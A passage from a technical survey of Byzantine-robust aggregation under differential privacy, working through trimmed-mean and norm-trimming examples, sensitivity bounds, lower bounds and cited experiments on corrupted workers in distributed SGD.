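where x̄_S is the mean of the vectors in S. Since nobody knows which vectors are honest, the inequality has to hold for every S that might be the honest set. It limits the squared error to κ times the variance of the honest vectors. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) still compares averaging rules by a coefficient of this kind.

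In the example, the honest variance is 0.033 and the squared error of coordinate-wise trimming is 0.075², or 0.0056, a ratio of 0.17. The proven coefficient for this rule is

κ = 6f/(n − 2f) · (n − f)/(n − 2f)

which is 4.5 for n = 8 and f = 2, so the example is far from the worst case. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.5 here. For a batch of 256 with f = 26, the coefficient of the coordinate-wise trimmed mean is 0.86, compared with 5.1 for the coordinate-wise median and a lower limit of 0.13.

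Norm-based trimming has no finite κ. Suppose all six honest gradients were (1, 0) and both corrupted ones were (−0.9, 0). The honest variance would be 0, so the definition would allow no error, but the rule would drop two honest gradients and return (0.37, 0). Allouah and colleagues, citing *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), say that norm-based trimming does not guarantee convergence even when all workers draw from the same data. This objection does not apply to the theorem of Gupta and colleagues, but only because the theorem assumes a strongly convex loss and a low corruption ratio.

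The coordinate-wise rule can be inaccurate for large models. Its κ does not depend on the number of parameters, d, but κ multiplies a variance summed over all of them. Suppose honest gradients have a standard deviation of at most s in any direction and a share α of the gradients is corrupt. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) puts the worst-case error of coordinate-wise trimming at about s·√(αd), compared with s·√α for the best estimators. With a million parameters, the first error is 1,000 times the second. High dimensions also make privacy noise a problem for coordinate-wise rules. Wang and colleagues report that one record can move a coordinate-wise median much further than it can move a mean.

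### Ties caused by clipping

Wang and colleagues' algorithm clips every gradient to length R before sorting. With R = 1, five of the eight gradients in the example have length exactly 1 after clipping: the honest (1.0, 0.2), (1.1, 0), (1.2, −0.2) and (1.0, 0), and the corrupted (−10, 0), which becomes (−1, 0). The corrupted gradient was easily the longest before clipping, but now it is tied with four honest ones. With F = 2, the algorithm drops two of the five, and which two depends on their order in the batch or on rounding errors.

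If the rule breaks ties at random, it drops the corrupted gradient two times in five. The mean is 0.63 when it does and about 0.30 when it doesn't. The average over all the possible choices is 0.43, slightly worse than the 0.47 from clipping without trimming. The clipped honest gradients alone would average 0.94.

Ties affect the result whenever more than F gradients in a batch have a length of R or more. If F or fewer do, the rule drops all of them. Private training often uses a small R to reduce the noise, and a small R makes ties more common.

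Sorting gradients by their original lengths before clipping avoids the problem. In the example, the rule then always drops (−10, 0) and (1.2, −0.2), and the remaining gradients have a mean of 0.63 after clipping. The short reversed gradient is still included, as it would be after any sort by length.

Wang and colleagues do not describe this variant, but a short derivation shows that its global sensitivity is still R. Fix F, and let T be the sum of the clipped versions of the m − F shortest gradients. Adding one record with gradient x gives a batch of m + 1 gradients, and the rule keeps m + 1 − F of them.

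- If x is among those kept, the other m − F are the same as before, and T changes by the clipped version of x.
- If x is among those dropped, the rule keeps the same m − F gradients as before and also the shortest one that it had previously dropped. T changes by the clipped version of that gradient.

In both cases the sum gains exactly one clipped gradient, whose length is at most R. Removing a record reverses the change. If the batch has fewer than F gradients, T is 0 before and after. The variant therefore needs no more noise in the worst case than the plain sum in DP-SGD.

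The derivation requires ties between original lengths to be broken by a rule that does not depend on the rest of the batch, such as a random number attached to each record. It also requires F to be a fixed number, not a percentage of the actual batch, whose size varies under random sampling. If F were a percentage, an extra record could raise both m and F by one, leaving the number of gradients kept unchanged. The new gradient could then replace another one, which would change the sum by up to 2R.

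Neither order preserves the (f, κ) guarantee. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) proves that clipping at any fixed bound before applying a robust rule loses this guarantee. For example, if every honest gradient is (3, 4) and R = 1, the result has a length of at most 1, while the honest mean has a length of 5 and the honest variance is 0. The paper instead sets the bound to the length of the (k + 1)th longest gradient in the batch, where k is 2(f/n)(n − f) rounded down. In a batch of eight with f = 2, this shortens the three longest gradients to the length of the fourth. This bound can grow without limit when all gradients are long, so it cannot replace R in private training.

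### How many gradients to trim

The best number to trim depends on the rule, as the example shows.

| Number trimmed (F, or f at each end) | Norm-based mean | Coordinate-wise mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.95 |

With norm-based trimming, every increase in F beyond 1 drops another honest gradient, so the short corrupted one makes up a larger share of those left. At F = 6, it is one of two remaining gradients, and the mean is −0.05. Setting F too low is just as harmful when the corrupted gradients are long. If both corrupted gradients had been (−10, 0), F = 1 would have left one of them and given a mean of −0.57.

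Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, measured the effect of a wrong guess. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. Either all clients were honest or four of them sent random noise. The table shows accuracy for clients with similar mixtures of the ten image classes and for clients with very different mixtures.

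| f used | No corruption, similar data | No corruption, different data | 4 corrupt, similar data | 4 corrupt, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 65.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 51.9% | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 48.5% | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| 5 | 77.7% | 47.3% | 75.8% | 49.8% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 43.4% | 74.0% | 43.7% |

When clients had similar data and four were corrupt, setting f one too low lost 50 points, while setting it three too high lost less than 2. When the clients' data differed, trimming too much also did harm, and f = 7 lost 22 points even without corruption. Chen and colleagues prove that for a rule designed to withstand f̂ corrupt clients when there are really f, the unavoidable squared error grows in proportion to f̂/(n − f − f̂) times the variance between honest clients. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) shows that many robust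 rules can fail even with no corrupt workers.

These results favour a generous f, but Chen and colleagues' experiment did not limit the length of the updates. In private training, a corrupted gradient left untrimmed adds at most R to the sum. Missing a few therefore does much less damage, which weakens the case for trimming more than necessary.

F also has to allow for variation between batches. If 10% of the records are corrupt and a batch holds about 256, the expected number of corrupted gradients is 25.6, with a standard deviation of about 5. F = 26 would be too low in almost half of all batches, while F = 36 would be enough in about 98% of them. In their fixed-F version, Wang and colleagues set F to 25% of the batch, or 64 out of 256. This is enough in more than 95% of batches at their highest corruption ratio, 20%, but on clean data it discards 64 uncorrupted gradients at every step.

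The corruption ratio is usually unknown. An engineer can estimate it from an audit of similar public records. Estimating it from the private data requires a differentially private query, which uses part of the privacy budget. Wang and colleagues' other version avoids a separate query by adjusting F with a noisy number the algorithm has already computed.

### Corruption within the honest spread

No trimming rule can remove all corruption, however well the engineer chooses F. Suppose a batch has six values of 1.0 and two of 0.8. If the two low values are corrupt, the correct answer is 1.0. If two of the high values are corrupt, the correct answer is the mean of the other six, which is 0.933. Any rule gives the same answer in both cases because the batch is the same, so it must be wrong by at least 0.033 in one of them. An attacker can add a bias this small at every step.

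The size of the possible bias depends on how much honest gradients differ, because if they were all the same, any deviation would stand out. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues prove in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) that with f corrupt clients out of n, no algorithm can guarantee a final squared gradient much smaller than (f/n)·G², where G² measures the variance between honest clients.

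Averaging gradients before trimming reduces their spread. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, each worker averages the gradients of its n examples, which reduces the unavoidable error from a corrupt share α of workers to about α/√n. A per-example gradient is the case n = 1, where the attacker can cause the most error. *Learning from History* instead uses momentum to average each worker's gradients over time, which makes a small but persistent bias easier to distinguish from the fluctuations in honest gradients. This works for workers that take part repeatedly, but it is much harder to apply to single examples because each appears in only a small share of the batches.

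A server also cannot identify malicious users with certainty from their history, because they can behave well for a while, as Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) point out in *SLSGD*.

Clean-label poisons, which carry correct labels like the images Geiping and colleagues designed, are even harder to remove. Each poison produces the correct gradient for a plausible example, and neither the gradient's length nor any single coordinate has to be unusual.

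Trimming can also be counterproductive when the corruption is ordinary wrong labels. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) derives error bounds for robust rules and the plain mean when some workers have wrong labels. The bound for robust rules depends on how much honest workers differ, while the bound for the plain mean depends on the share of poisoned workers and how far wrong labels can shift their gradients. If honest workers differ a lot and the labels shift gradients only a little, the plain mean has the smaller error. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds that poisoned data harms a model's performance on new examples less than arbitrary Byzantine behaviour. A team that expects only bad data may therefore need less protection than the worst-case theory suggests.

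### Ranking examples by loss

A wrong label can produce a short gradient and a large loss. In the earlier linear-regression example, the input of length 0.01 with a residual of 100 had an ordinary-looking gradient, but its loss, half the squared residual, was 5,000, so ranking examples by loss would put it at the top.

Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026), in *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study a method that draws k examples at every step, computes their losses and keeps the fraction q with the lowest losses. It then picks one of these at random and takes an ordinary SGD step on it. With q = 1 this is plain SGD, and with q = 1/k it always uses the example with the lowest loss of the k.

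In experiments on polynomial regression and two kinds of linear classifier, values of q between these extremes often worked best, and the best value was frequently near the share of clean data. Training tended to stall when the method always chose the lowest loss, because it kept selecting examples that the model already fit closely.

Their strongest guarantee requires large samples. If the whole dataset contains s corrupted examples, both q·k and (1 − q)·k must exceed s, so k must exceed 2s. With 6,000 corrupted records out of 60,000, every step would need more than 12,000 loss computations. The proof also assumes convex losses and a model that can fit every clean example perfectly. A second analysis allows smaller samples, but its convergence rate depends on how often the method selects a corrupted example.

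Haddock and colleagues do not add privacy, but the derivation for sorting by unclipped length also applies here because it requires only that each record's score depend on nothing but that record and the current model. An algorithm could therefore drop the F examples with the highest losses, then clip and sum the remaining gradients, and the global sensitivity would again be R.

Loss filtering and gradient trimming miss different kinds of corruption. Loss filtering cannot detect a gradient that a faulty machine altered after computing the loss correctly, such as (−10, 0) in the example. It can also miss clean-label poisons, because their labels are correct and a model can fit them with a low loss.

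## Deciding whether noise is added before or after trimming

Trimming rules compare gradients with one another, so the order usually depends on whether participants trust the server with their raw gradients. If they do, the server can trim first and add noise afterwards. Otherwise, each participant has to add noise before sending its gradient, and the server trims the noisy gradients. The order has a large effect on accuracy.

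### Two pipelines

A trusted server may see raw gradients. It follows DP-SGD, with trimming inserted before the noise.

1. **Clip.** The server computes the per-example gradients, or collects them from workers, and clips each one to length R.
2. **Trim.** It drops the most extreme gradients and adds up the rest.
3. **Add noise.** It adds Gaussian noise to the sum, once.

A curious server follows the protocol but may study everything it receives. The workers therefore do more of the work.

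1. **Clip.** Each worker draws b of its own examples, clips their gradients to length R and averages them.
2. **Add noise.** The worker adds Gaussian noise to its average and sends the result.
3. **Trim.** The server trims the noisy messages and averages the rest.

A bank that trains on its own records can add noise after trimming. Hospitals that aren't allowed to show their gradients to an outside operator need to add noise before sending them to be trimmed.

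The privacy argument is simpler with a curious server. Each message is already private when it leaves the worker, and no later computation can undo that, so the server can use any trimming rule without weakening privacy. With a trusted server, the privacy argument has to account for the trimming rule, because the server must add enough noise to make the trimmed sum private.

The drawback of the second pipeline is that it leaves more noise in the average. For the same noise multiplier and examples, n workers who each add their own noise leave √n times as much as a trusted server that adds it once, or ten times as much with 100 workers.

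A trusted server can trim single examples, but a curious server can only trim a worker's whole message. If 5% of a hospital's scans have wrong labels, a curious server cannot remove them. The hospital is allowed to see its own gradients, though, so it can trim them before adding noise, provided it calibrates the noise to the trimmed result. The server's trimming then deals with hospitals whose entire message is wrong.

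### How corrupted workers hide in the noise

If a model has 10,000 parameters, R = 1, and workers add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every coordinate, then an honest message is the sum of a gradient of length at most 1 and a noise vector of length about √10,000 = 100. The noise vector's length varies little, so nearly all honest messages have a length between 98 and 102.

A corrupted worker can skip the noise and send +1 in every coordinate. Its message has length 100, like the others, and no single coordinate looks odd, because about 16% of honest values are above +1. If 10% of the workers do this, they shift the average by 0.1 in every coordinate. The total shift has length 10, while the honest signal has length at most 1.

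Trimming makes this slightly worse. Suppose the server uses a coordinate-wise trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom 10% of values. With many workers, honest values above about 1.22 fill the top tenth, so the server drops only honest values. The corrupted values then make up an eighth of what remains, and the shift grows from 10 to 12.5. Norm-based trimming fails too. If the corrupted workers shorten their messages to a norm of 97, the longest tenth that the server drops are all honest, and the shift is about 10.8. As Qi, Wang and Huang point out in *Towards the Robustness of Differentially Private Federated Learning*, honest gradients with strong noise can look more like outliers than poisoned gradients without noise.

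The honest workers' noise also disturbs the average. With 100 workers, it causes a random error of about 9.5 per step, almost as large as the corrupted shift. But over 100 steps this error grows only to about 95, while the honest signal can add up to 100 and the corrupted shift, even without trimming, to 1,000. More workers would reduce the random error but not the shift, as long as the corrupted share stayed at 10%.

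### The claim that the two do not fit together

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, were the first to analyse this problem in theory. They started from a criterion by Blanchard and colleagues, which requires the expected output of an averaging rule to stay within a fixed angle of the true gradient. Nobody can check this directly, because it depends on what the corrupted workers send. Researchers instead check a condition that is enough to guarantee it:

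√(V + d·s²) / ‖∇‖ ≤ k(n, f)

Here V is the variance of honest gradients, d the number of parameters, s the standard deviation of the privacy noise on each coordinate, and ‖∇‖ the length of the true gradient. The limit k depends on the averaging rule and falls as the number of corrupted workers, f, rises.

Without privacy, s is 0 and the number of parameters, d, does not appear separately in the inequality. With privacy, s is proportional to R/(bε), and the true gradient's norm is at most R. The left side is therefore at least of order √d/(bε). To keep it below k, either the batch size b has to grow with √d or the corrupted share f/n has to shrink.

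How fast the tolerable share f/n shrinks as the model grows depends on the aggregation rule. For minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the n − f messages that lie closest together, the condition can hold only if f/n is at most of order b/(√d + b). For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the limit is of order b²/(d + b²). For large models, the first limit falls roughly as 1/√d and the second as 1/d.

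The constants in the proofs determine how many corrupted workers each method can tolerate. With 10,000 parameters, δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε close to 1 for a single step, a batch of 50 per worker allows at most 1.8% corrupted workers under minimum-diameter averaging and 0.13% under the trimmed mean. A batch of 500 raises the limits to about 15% and 10.5%. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues put the necessary batch size at more than 5,000, which they call clearly impractical.

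Guerraoui and colleagues tested the conflict on a much smaller model, a linear classifier with 69 parameters that recognises phishing websites. Five of the 11 workers were corrupted, and the server used minimum-diameter averaging. With batches of 50, training coped with either the attack or the noise alone, but the two together noticeably weakened the protection. With batches of 500, it coped with both together. They therefore describe an antagonism rather than a strict impossibility. The share of corrupted workers was also close to one half, the point at which no aggregation rule can work.

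Another theorem in the paper shows that, for strongly convex losses, the error after T steps with noise can be of order d·ln(1/δ)/(T·b²·ε²), whichever rule the server uses, compared with order 1/T without noise. This is weaker evidence of a conflict with robustness, because the error of private training grows with the number of parameters even when nobody is corrupt.

In a follow-up, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) proved that no aggregation rule meets the condition once workers add noise. Near a minimum, the true gradient shrinks to 0 but the noise does not, so the ratio of noise to gradient grows without limit.

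They relaxed the condition to apply only where the true gradient is longer than some threshold η. Training then converges until the gradient's length is about η, and may stall there. The relaxed condition can hold only if η² is at least of order d·ln(1/δ)/(bMε), where M is the size of the dataset. Larger batches and a better choice of rule lower this bound. With both, they trained neural networks to reasonable accuracy on two small image datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In a note now at the top of the paper, they describe their criterion as restrictive and refer readers to a later analysis.

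### A lower bound with three parts

That analysis is in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023), where Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues argue that the old criterion is sufficient but not necessary for convergence, so a rule that fails it may still work. They studied how much error any algorithm must make, rather than testing particular rules.

Suppose each of n workers holds N records, up to f workers are corrupt, and everything an honest worker sends during the whole of training is (ε, δ)-private. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the training error of any such algorithm is at least

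d/(ε²nN²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²N²) + (f/n) · G²

where G² measures the variance between honest workers' gradients.

The term d/(ε²nN²) is the error due to privacy alone. It grows with the number of parameters because every coordinate needs noise, and falls with the number of workers because their noise partly cancels. The term (f/n)·G² is the error due to robustness alone, which no robust rule can avoid, even without noise.

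The remaining term, (f/n)/(ε²N²), appears only when an algorithm has to be both private and robust. To prove it, Allouah and colleagues construct a case with two groups of workers whose data contradict each other, plus one more worker whose data are private. Either group could be the corrupt one, so the algorithm's answer has to be acceptable in both cases. They show that an algorithm with a small error would also reveal the private worker's average quite accurately, which differential privacy limits. The answer reveals more about that average when more workers may be corrupt.

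For the best possible rule, the lower bound on this interaction error is f/d times the error from privacy alone, which is negligible in large models. For coordinate-wise rules, the proven guarantee is worse by a factor of d. The table gives the errors for 100 workers, 10 of them corrupt, and 10,000 parameters, in units of 1/(εN)².

| Cost | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy alone | d/n | 100 |
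| Interaction, lower bound for any rule | f/n | 0.1 |
| Interaction, guarantee for coordinate-wise rules | d·f/n | 1,000 |

The two sides therefore agree that the trimmed mean's guarantee weakens as the model grows, but they disagree about whether every other aggregation rule must have the same problem.

The proof of the privacy part of the lower bound requires a very small ε, below about 0.007 for 100 workers with 1,000 records each. Allouah and colleagues note that another technique would remove this requirement but slightly weaken the bound.

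### Looking for a shared direction

Smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA) is the rule that matches the lower bound, apart from a logarithmic factor. For every possible group of n − f messages, it measures the variance in the direction in which the messages vary most. It then averages the messages in the group for which this variance is smallest.

This can expose the corrupted workers in the example with 10,000 parameters. Their messages have ordinary lengths and coordinates, but they all point the same way. Each has a component of 100 in that direction, while honest messages rarely have one above 4. With 100 workers, 90 honest messages have a variance of about 133 in their most variable direction. A group that contains two of the identical corrupted messages has a variance of more than 200 in the shared direction, so SMEA would keep at most one or so. This reduces the shift from 12.5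 to about 1.

An attacker who knows the rule can disguise the shared direction by adding noise to the corrupted workers' gradients, but the proven guarantees allow for this. For 100 workers, 10 of them corrupt, they limit the error to about 8.7 for SMEA and about 91 for the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. With 10,000 workers and the same corrupted share, the limit for SMEA falls to about 1.5, because the honest workers' noise then varies by about the same amount in every direction. The limit for the trimmed mean hardly changes, because it depends on the total variance over all coordinates.

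SMEA is far too slow for most uses. With 100 workers, 10 of them corrupt, it has to check about 17 trillion groups, and the computation for each group grows with d³, where d is the number of model parameters. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2023) describes a successor called CAF that avoids checking every group. CAF's computation grows only in proportion to the number of corrupted workers, but it still grows with d³, which is 10²¹ for a model with ten million parameters.

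Momentum also reduces the problem and takes less computation. The algorithm of Allouah and colleagues uses it together with SMEA. Each worker sends a running average of its noisy gradients instead of the latest one. If the running average keeps 99% of its old value at each step, the noise in it settles at about 7% of its original size. In the example, honest messages then have a length of about 7 instead of 100. Corrupted workers have to stay within that smaller spread, so the shift they can cause in the trimmed mean falls from 12.5 to about 0.9. Averaging does not weaken the privacy guarantee because the gradients are already noisy. However, the average includes older gradients that are partly out of date, so the learning rate has to be small.

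The paper's experiments used the same kind of phishing classifier as in 2021, again with 69 parameters. Three of the seven workers were corrupt, so SMEA had only 35 groups to check. The researchers tried four attacks at ε = 1.14, 0.32 and 0.19, and accuracy with SMEA fell as the privacy requirement became stricter. They also tested a faster filtering rule in place of SMEA. The results support the theory on a small problem but provide little evidence about neural networks.

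### With a trusted server, privacy can bring robustness

*Privacy Induces Robustness* (Georgiev and Hopkins, 2022) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that some private algorithms are automatically robust. It assumes that one party holds all the data, so privacy only has to cover what that party releases.

Their argument uses group privacy, which implies that corrupting k records can multiply the probability of a bad answer from a private algorithm by at most e^(kε). With 10,000 records, ε = 0.1 and 1% of the records corrupt, this factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An algorithm that fails once in a billion runs on clean data would then fail at most about once in 45,000 runs on the corrupted data. With 10% corrupt, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, and the failure rate on clean data would have to be below 10⁻⁴⁵ to guarantee a rate below 1% on corrupted data.

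Georgiev and Hopkins show that the best private algorithms for many basic statistical problems achieve failure rates this low. The argument requires δ to be 0 or exponentially small, so it does not cover DP-SGD as normally run, with δ around 10⁻⁵. Many of the algorithms it does cover take exponential time. Georgiev and Hopkins also designed a linear-time method for estimating a mean with few nonzero entries, but its failure rate is too high for the theorem to guarantee that it is robust.

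The result does not contradict the lower bound for a curious server. Noise does not make outliers harder to detect when one party holds the data and adds noise only to the final answer, but if every worker adds noise, corrupted workers can imitate the noisy messages.

### A small test of noise followed by trimming

*Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) tested the second pipeline with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. The task used synthetic data imitating fraud detection, with 12,000 examples, 24 features, and about 30% of examples in the minority class. Twenty clients trained for 60 rounds, and five of them reversed and doubled their updates. The server dropped the top and bottom 30% of values in each coordinate and averaged the remaining 8 of 20.

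The F1 score in the table measures how well the model finds the minority class, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Corrupted clients | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0 | 0.841 | 0.722 |
| Plain averaging | 5 | 0.677 | 0.030 |
| Noise only | 5 | 0.663 | 0.024 |
| Trimming only | 5 | 0.767 | 0.393 |
| Noise, then trimming | 5 | 0.651 | 0.119 |

Noise removed most of the benefit of trimming. The model with both still found more of the minority class than the one with noise alone, but its accuracy was slightly lower. Its accuracy was also below the roughly 0.70 that a model would get by always predicting the majority class, so of the attacked models, only the one with trimming alone was useful. When Nayak increased the noise further, the advantage of trimming over plain averaging shrank.

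The direction of these results fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. The paper uses one synthetic dataset and reports no repeated runs or error bars, so a difference such as 0.651 against 0.663 may be due to chance.

The privacy figures are also too favourable. Nayak approximates the privacy loss as

ε ≈ (q/σ) · √(2T·ln(1/δ))

with q = 1/20, as if each client had a one-in-twenty chance of taking part in a round. In the experiment all 20 clients take part in every round, so q should be 1. At σ = 0.2, T = 60 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives ε ≈ 9.3 with q = 1/20 and about 186 with q = 1. Even 186 is too low, because the formula omits a term that dominates when the noise is this small. Standard Rényi accounting gives about 936. The clients therefore lost most of the benefit of trimming in return for almost no formal privacy.

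### Newer results on noise and clipping

The lower bound concerns the error on the training data. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) studied the generalization error, which is the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. They found that more noise can widen or narrow this gap, depending on how much noise there already is.

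Their analysis compares training on two datasets that differ in one honest record. The gap is small if the two models behave almost alike. If corrupted workers can tell from the honest messages which dataset is in use, they can push the model in a different direction for each one. They can tell when privacy is weak, and extra noise then only gives them more room to push. Once privacy is strong enough that they can no longer detect the record, extra noise makes the two models more alike. This change happens when ε is roughly of order √ln(1/δ), which is 3.4 for δ = 10⁻⁵, though the constant factor is not known.

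Strong noise still has a drawback. A model's loss on new data is its training loss plus the generalization gap, so a model that has learned nothing has no gap but can still have a high loss. Boudou and colleagues' result does not change the lower bound on training error.

Another weakness of the earlier theory is that the 2023 convergence proof assumes no gradient is ever longer than the clipping bound R, so clipping never changes anything. This assumption fails even for a simple quadratic loss, whose gradient grows without limit away from the minimum. It also fails in private training with a small R.

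*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It proves convergence for an algorithm that combines clipping, two layers of momentum and a robust averaging rule. The proof covers non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, and requires only that gradients change smoothly with the parameters and that sampling noise is rarely extreme. The experiments used small networks on MNIST, so they do not test whether the method scales.

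The same conflict arises without a server. In *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning*, Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023) analysed networks in which participants send noisy models directly to their neighbours and apply a robust rule to the models they receive. Privacy noise again increased the error caused by robust averaging, for the trimmed mean as well as for other rules.

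### Reducing the cost when the server is curious

The number of records per worker, N, matters most. Both privacy-related terms in the lower bound scale as 1/N², so doubling the records at each worker cuts them to a quarter. Ten hospitals with 100,000 scans each are in a much better position than a million phones with one record each, even though both groups hold a million records in total. With one record per worker, every message needs enough noise to hide that worker's entire dataset.

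Weaker privacy also helps, as do larger batches and momentum. With everything else fixed, doubling ε allows four times the corrupted share for the same interaction error. If there are few workers and the model is small, the server can feasibly run SMEA or a filter that detects shared directions.

Participants may also agree on an arrangement between fully trusting the server and not trusting it at all. Allouah and colleagues list two in their position paper: a trusted shuffler that mixes messages so the server cannot tell who sent which, and secret random numbers that workers share to add correlated noise. Correlated noise can hide each message and still largely cancel in the average. But if the server trims some messages, the noise they would have cancelled stays in the average.

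## Setting the noise by the worst case

When a trusted server trims before adding noise, the global sensitivity of the trimmed result determines how much noise the server must add. The simplest method sets the noise at every step to σ times that sensitivity. Wang and colleagues use this worst-case method as the baseline in their experiments and call it TSGD+Gaussian.

### Trimming by length

Suppose a model has one parameter, a clipping bound of R = 1 and five gradients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. With F = 2, norm-based trimming keeps the three smallest.

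| Change to the batch | Gradients kept | Trimmed sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.1 | |
| Add 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.4 | +0.3 |
| Add 0.95 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 2.0 | +0.9 |
| Remove 0.4 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Remove 1.0 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

The earlier argument for sorting by unclipped length also applies here. With F fixed, adding or removing a record changes the sum by exactly one clipped gradient, which may not be the record's own, as when adding 0.95 puts 0.9 back into the sum.

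The global sensitivity is therefore R, the same as for the plain sum in DP-SGD. Trimming cannot lower it, because in a batch where every gradient has length R, any addition changes the sum by R. In most batches the change is smaller, since it cannot exceed the length of the shortest dropped gradient, but the worst-case version does not use this bound.

Replacing one gradient with another removes one and adds one, so the sum can move by up to 2R. Trimming doesn't prevent this. If a gradient is slightly shorter than R and the batch has at least F longer ones, trimming keeps that gradient both before and after its direction is reversed, and the reversal moves the sum by almost 2R.

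### Trimming each coordinate

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean is easiest to analyze starting with replacement. In an example with five values, four are fixed at 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, the fifth, h, varies, and the rule trims one value at each end. While h lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the result is (0.9 + h + 1.1)/3, so it moves a third as fast as h. Once h passes 1.2, the rule drops h and keeps 1.2, so the result stays at 1.067 however large h becomes. The result stays at 0.933 when h is below 0.8.

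Xiang and colleagues prove the general version. With n values and f trimmed at each end, the trimmed mean is flat at both ends and has a slope of 1/(n − 2f) in between. One input can therefore move each coordinate of the result by at most its own change in that coordinate, divided by n − 2f. Squaring these changes and adding them up over all coordinates gives the same factor for whole vectors. If C is the clipping bound, a replaced gradient changes by at most 2C, so

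global sensitivity ≤ 2C/(n − 2f)

The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. It also does not depend on the length of anyone else's gradient, so it still protects honest participants when corrupted ones ignore the clipping rule.

This bound does not carry over to adding or removing a gradient. 2C cannot simply be halved, because one added gradient can change the trimmed sum (the sum of the n − 2f middle values in each coordinate) by more than C. In one example, C = 1, f = 2 and there are five gradients of length 1: three copies of (0.71, 0.71, 0), then (0.71, 0, 0.71) and (0, 0.71, 0.71). Their trimmed sum is (0.71, 0.71, 0). After (0, 0, 1) is added, the rule keeps two values per coordinate instead of one, and the sum becomes (1.41, 1.41, 0.71). The change is (0.71, 0.71, 0.71), which has length 1.22.

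The change can be longer than any single gradient because different gradients re-enter the sum in different coordinates, but it is bounded. In each coordinate, the sum gains either a value no larger in size than the new gradient's own or a value that more than half of the batch matches or exceeds in size. Coordinates of the first kind contribute a length of at most C and those of the second kind at most √2·C, so the change is at most √3·C, or about 1.73C. Engineers who want add-or-remove privacy with this rule should scale the noise to this bound.

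### The same noise on a smaller sum

Norm-based trimming needs no more noise on the gradient sum than DP-SGD, but it averages fewer gradients, so the noise in the average is larger. With σ = 1.1 and R = 1, averaging 192 gradients instead of 256 raises the noise on each coordinate by a third, from 0.0043 to 0.0057. In general, this factor is m/(m − F) for norm-based trimming and n/(n − 2f) for the coordinate-wise rule, because the coordinate-wise rule drops two values for every corrupted one it must tolerate.

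| Corrupted gradients covered, out of 256 | Norm-based: kept | Extra noise | Coordinate-wise: kept | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 230 | 11% | 204 | 25% |
| 64 | 192 | 33% | 128 | 100% |
| 100 | 156 | 64% | 56 | 357% |

The same doubling appears with 1,000 clients and f = 250, where 500 values remain in each coordinate. (The coordinate-wise column compares replacement with replacement. Under add-or-remove privacy, the factor of up to 1.73 comes on top.)

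A higher learning rate does not help, because it enlarges the noise along with the signal. The engineer can lower σ by a quarter to offset the extra third, but the Rényi privacy loss grows with 1/σ², so the loss at each step is then 1.78 times as large. Drawing 341 examples instead of 256, so that about 256 remain after trimming, increases the privacy loss by roughly the same factor, because it raises the sampling rate. Offsetting the doubling in either way multiplies the privacy loss by about four.

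Counting the trimmed gradients can understate how much signal is lost, because norm-based trimming removes the longest ones. Suppose 64 of 256 honest gradients have length 1, the other 192 have length 0.5, and all point the same way. Trimming the 64 longest reduces the length of the sum from 160 to 96, so the noise grows by two thirds relative to the signal, twice the increase in the table.

### ByzULDP: a private trimmed mean of clients

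Xiang and colleagues give the most complete analysis of noise on a coordinate-wise trimmed mean. Their algorithm, ByzULDP, protects whole clients, so neighbouring datasets differ in all of one honest client's data. It does not protect the privacy of corrupted clients, which may work together and react to everything the server has published. The server is trusted, as it might be in a hospital network where the operator is legally accountable.

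A round goes as follows.

1. **Clients.** Each honest client computes a gradient on a small batch, clips it to length C and mixes it into a running average, m ← αm + (1 − α)g. It sends m to the server. Corrupted clients send anything they like.
2. **Server momentum.** The server mixes each message with its own last noisy result, giving βr + (1 − β)m, where r is that result.
3. **Trimming.** It takes the coordinate-wise trimmed mean of these mixtures.
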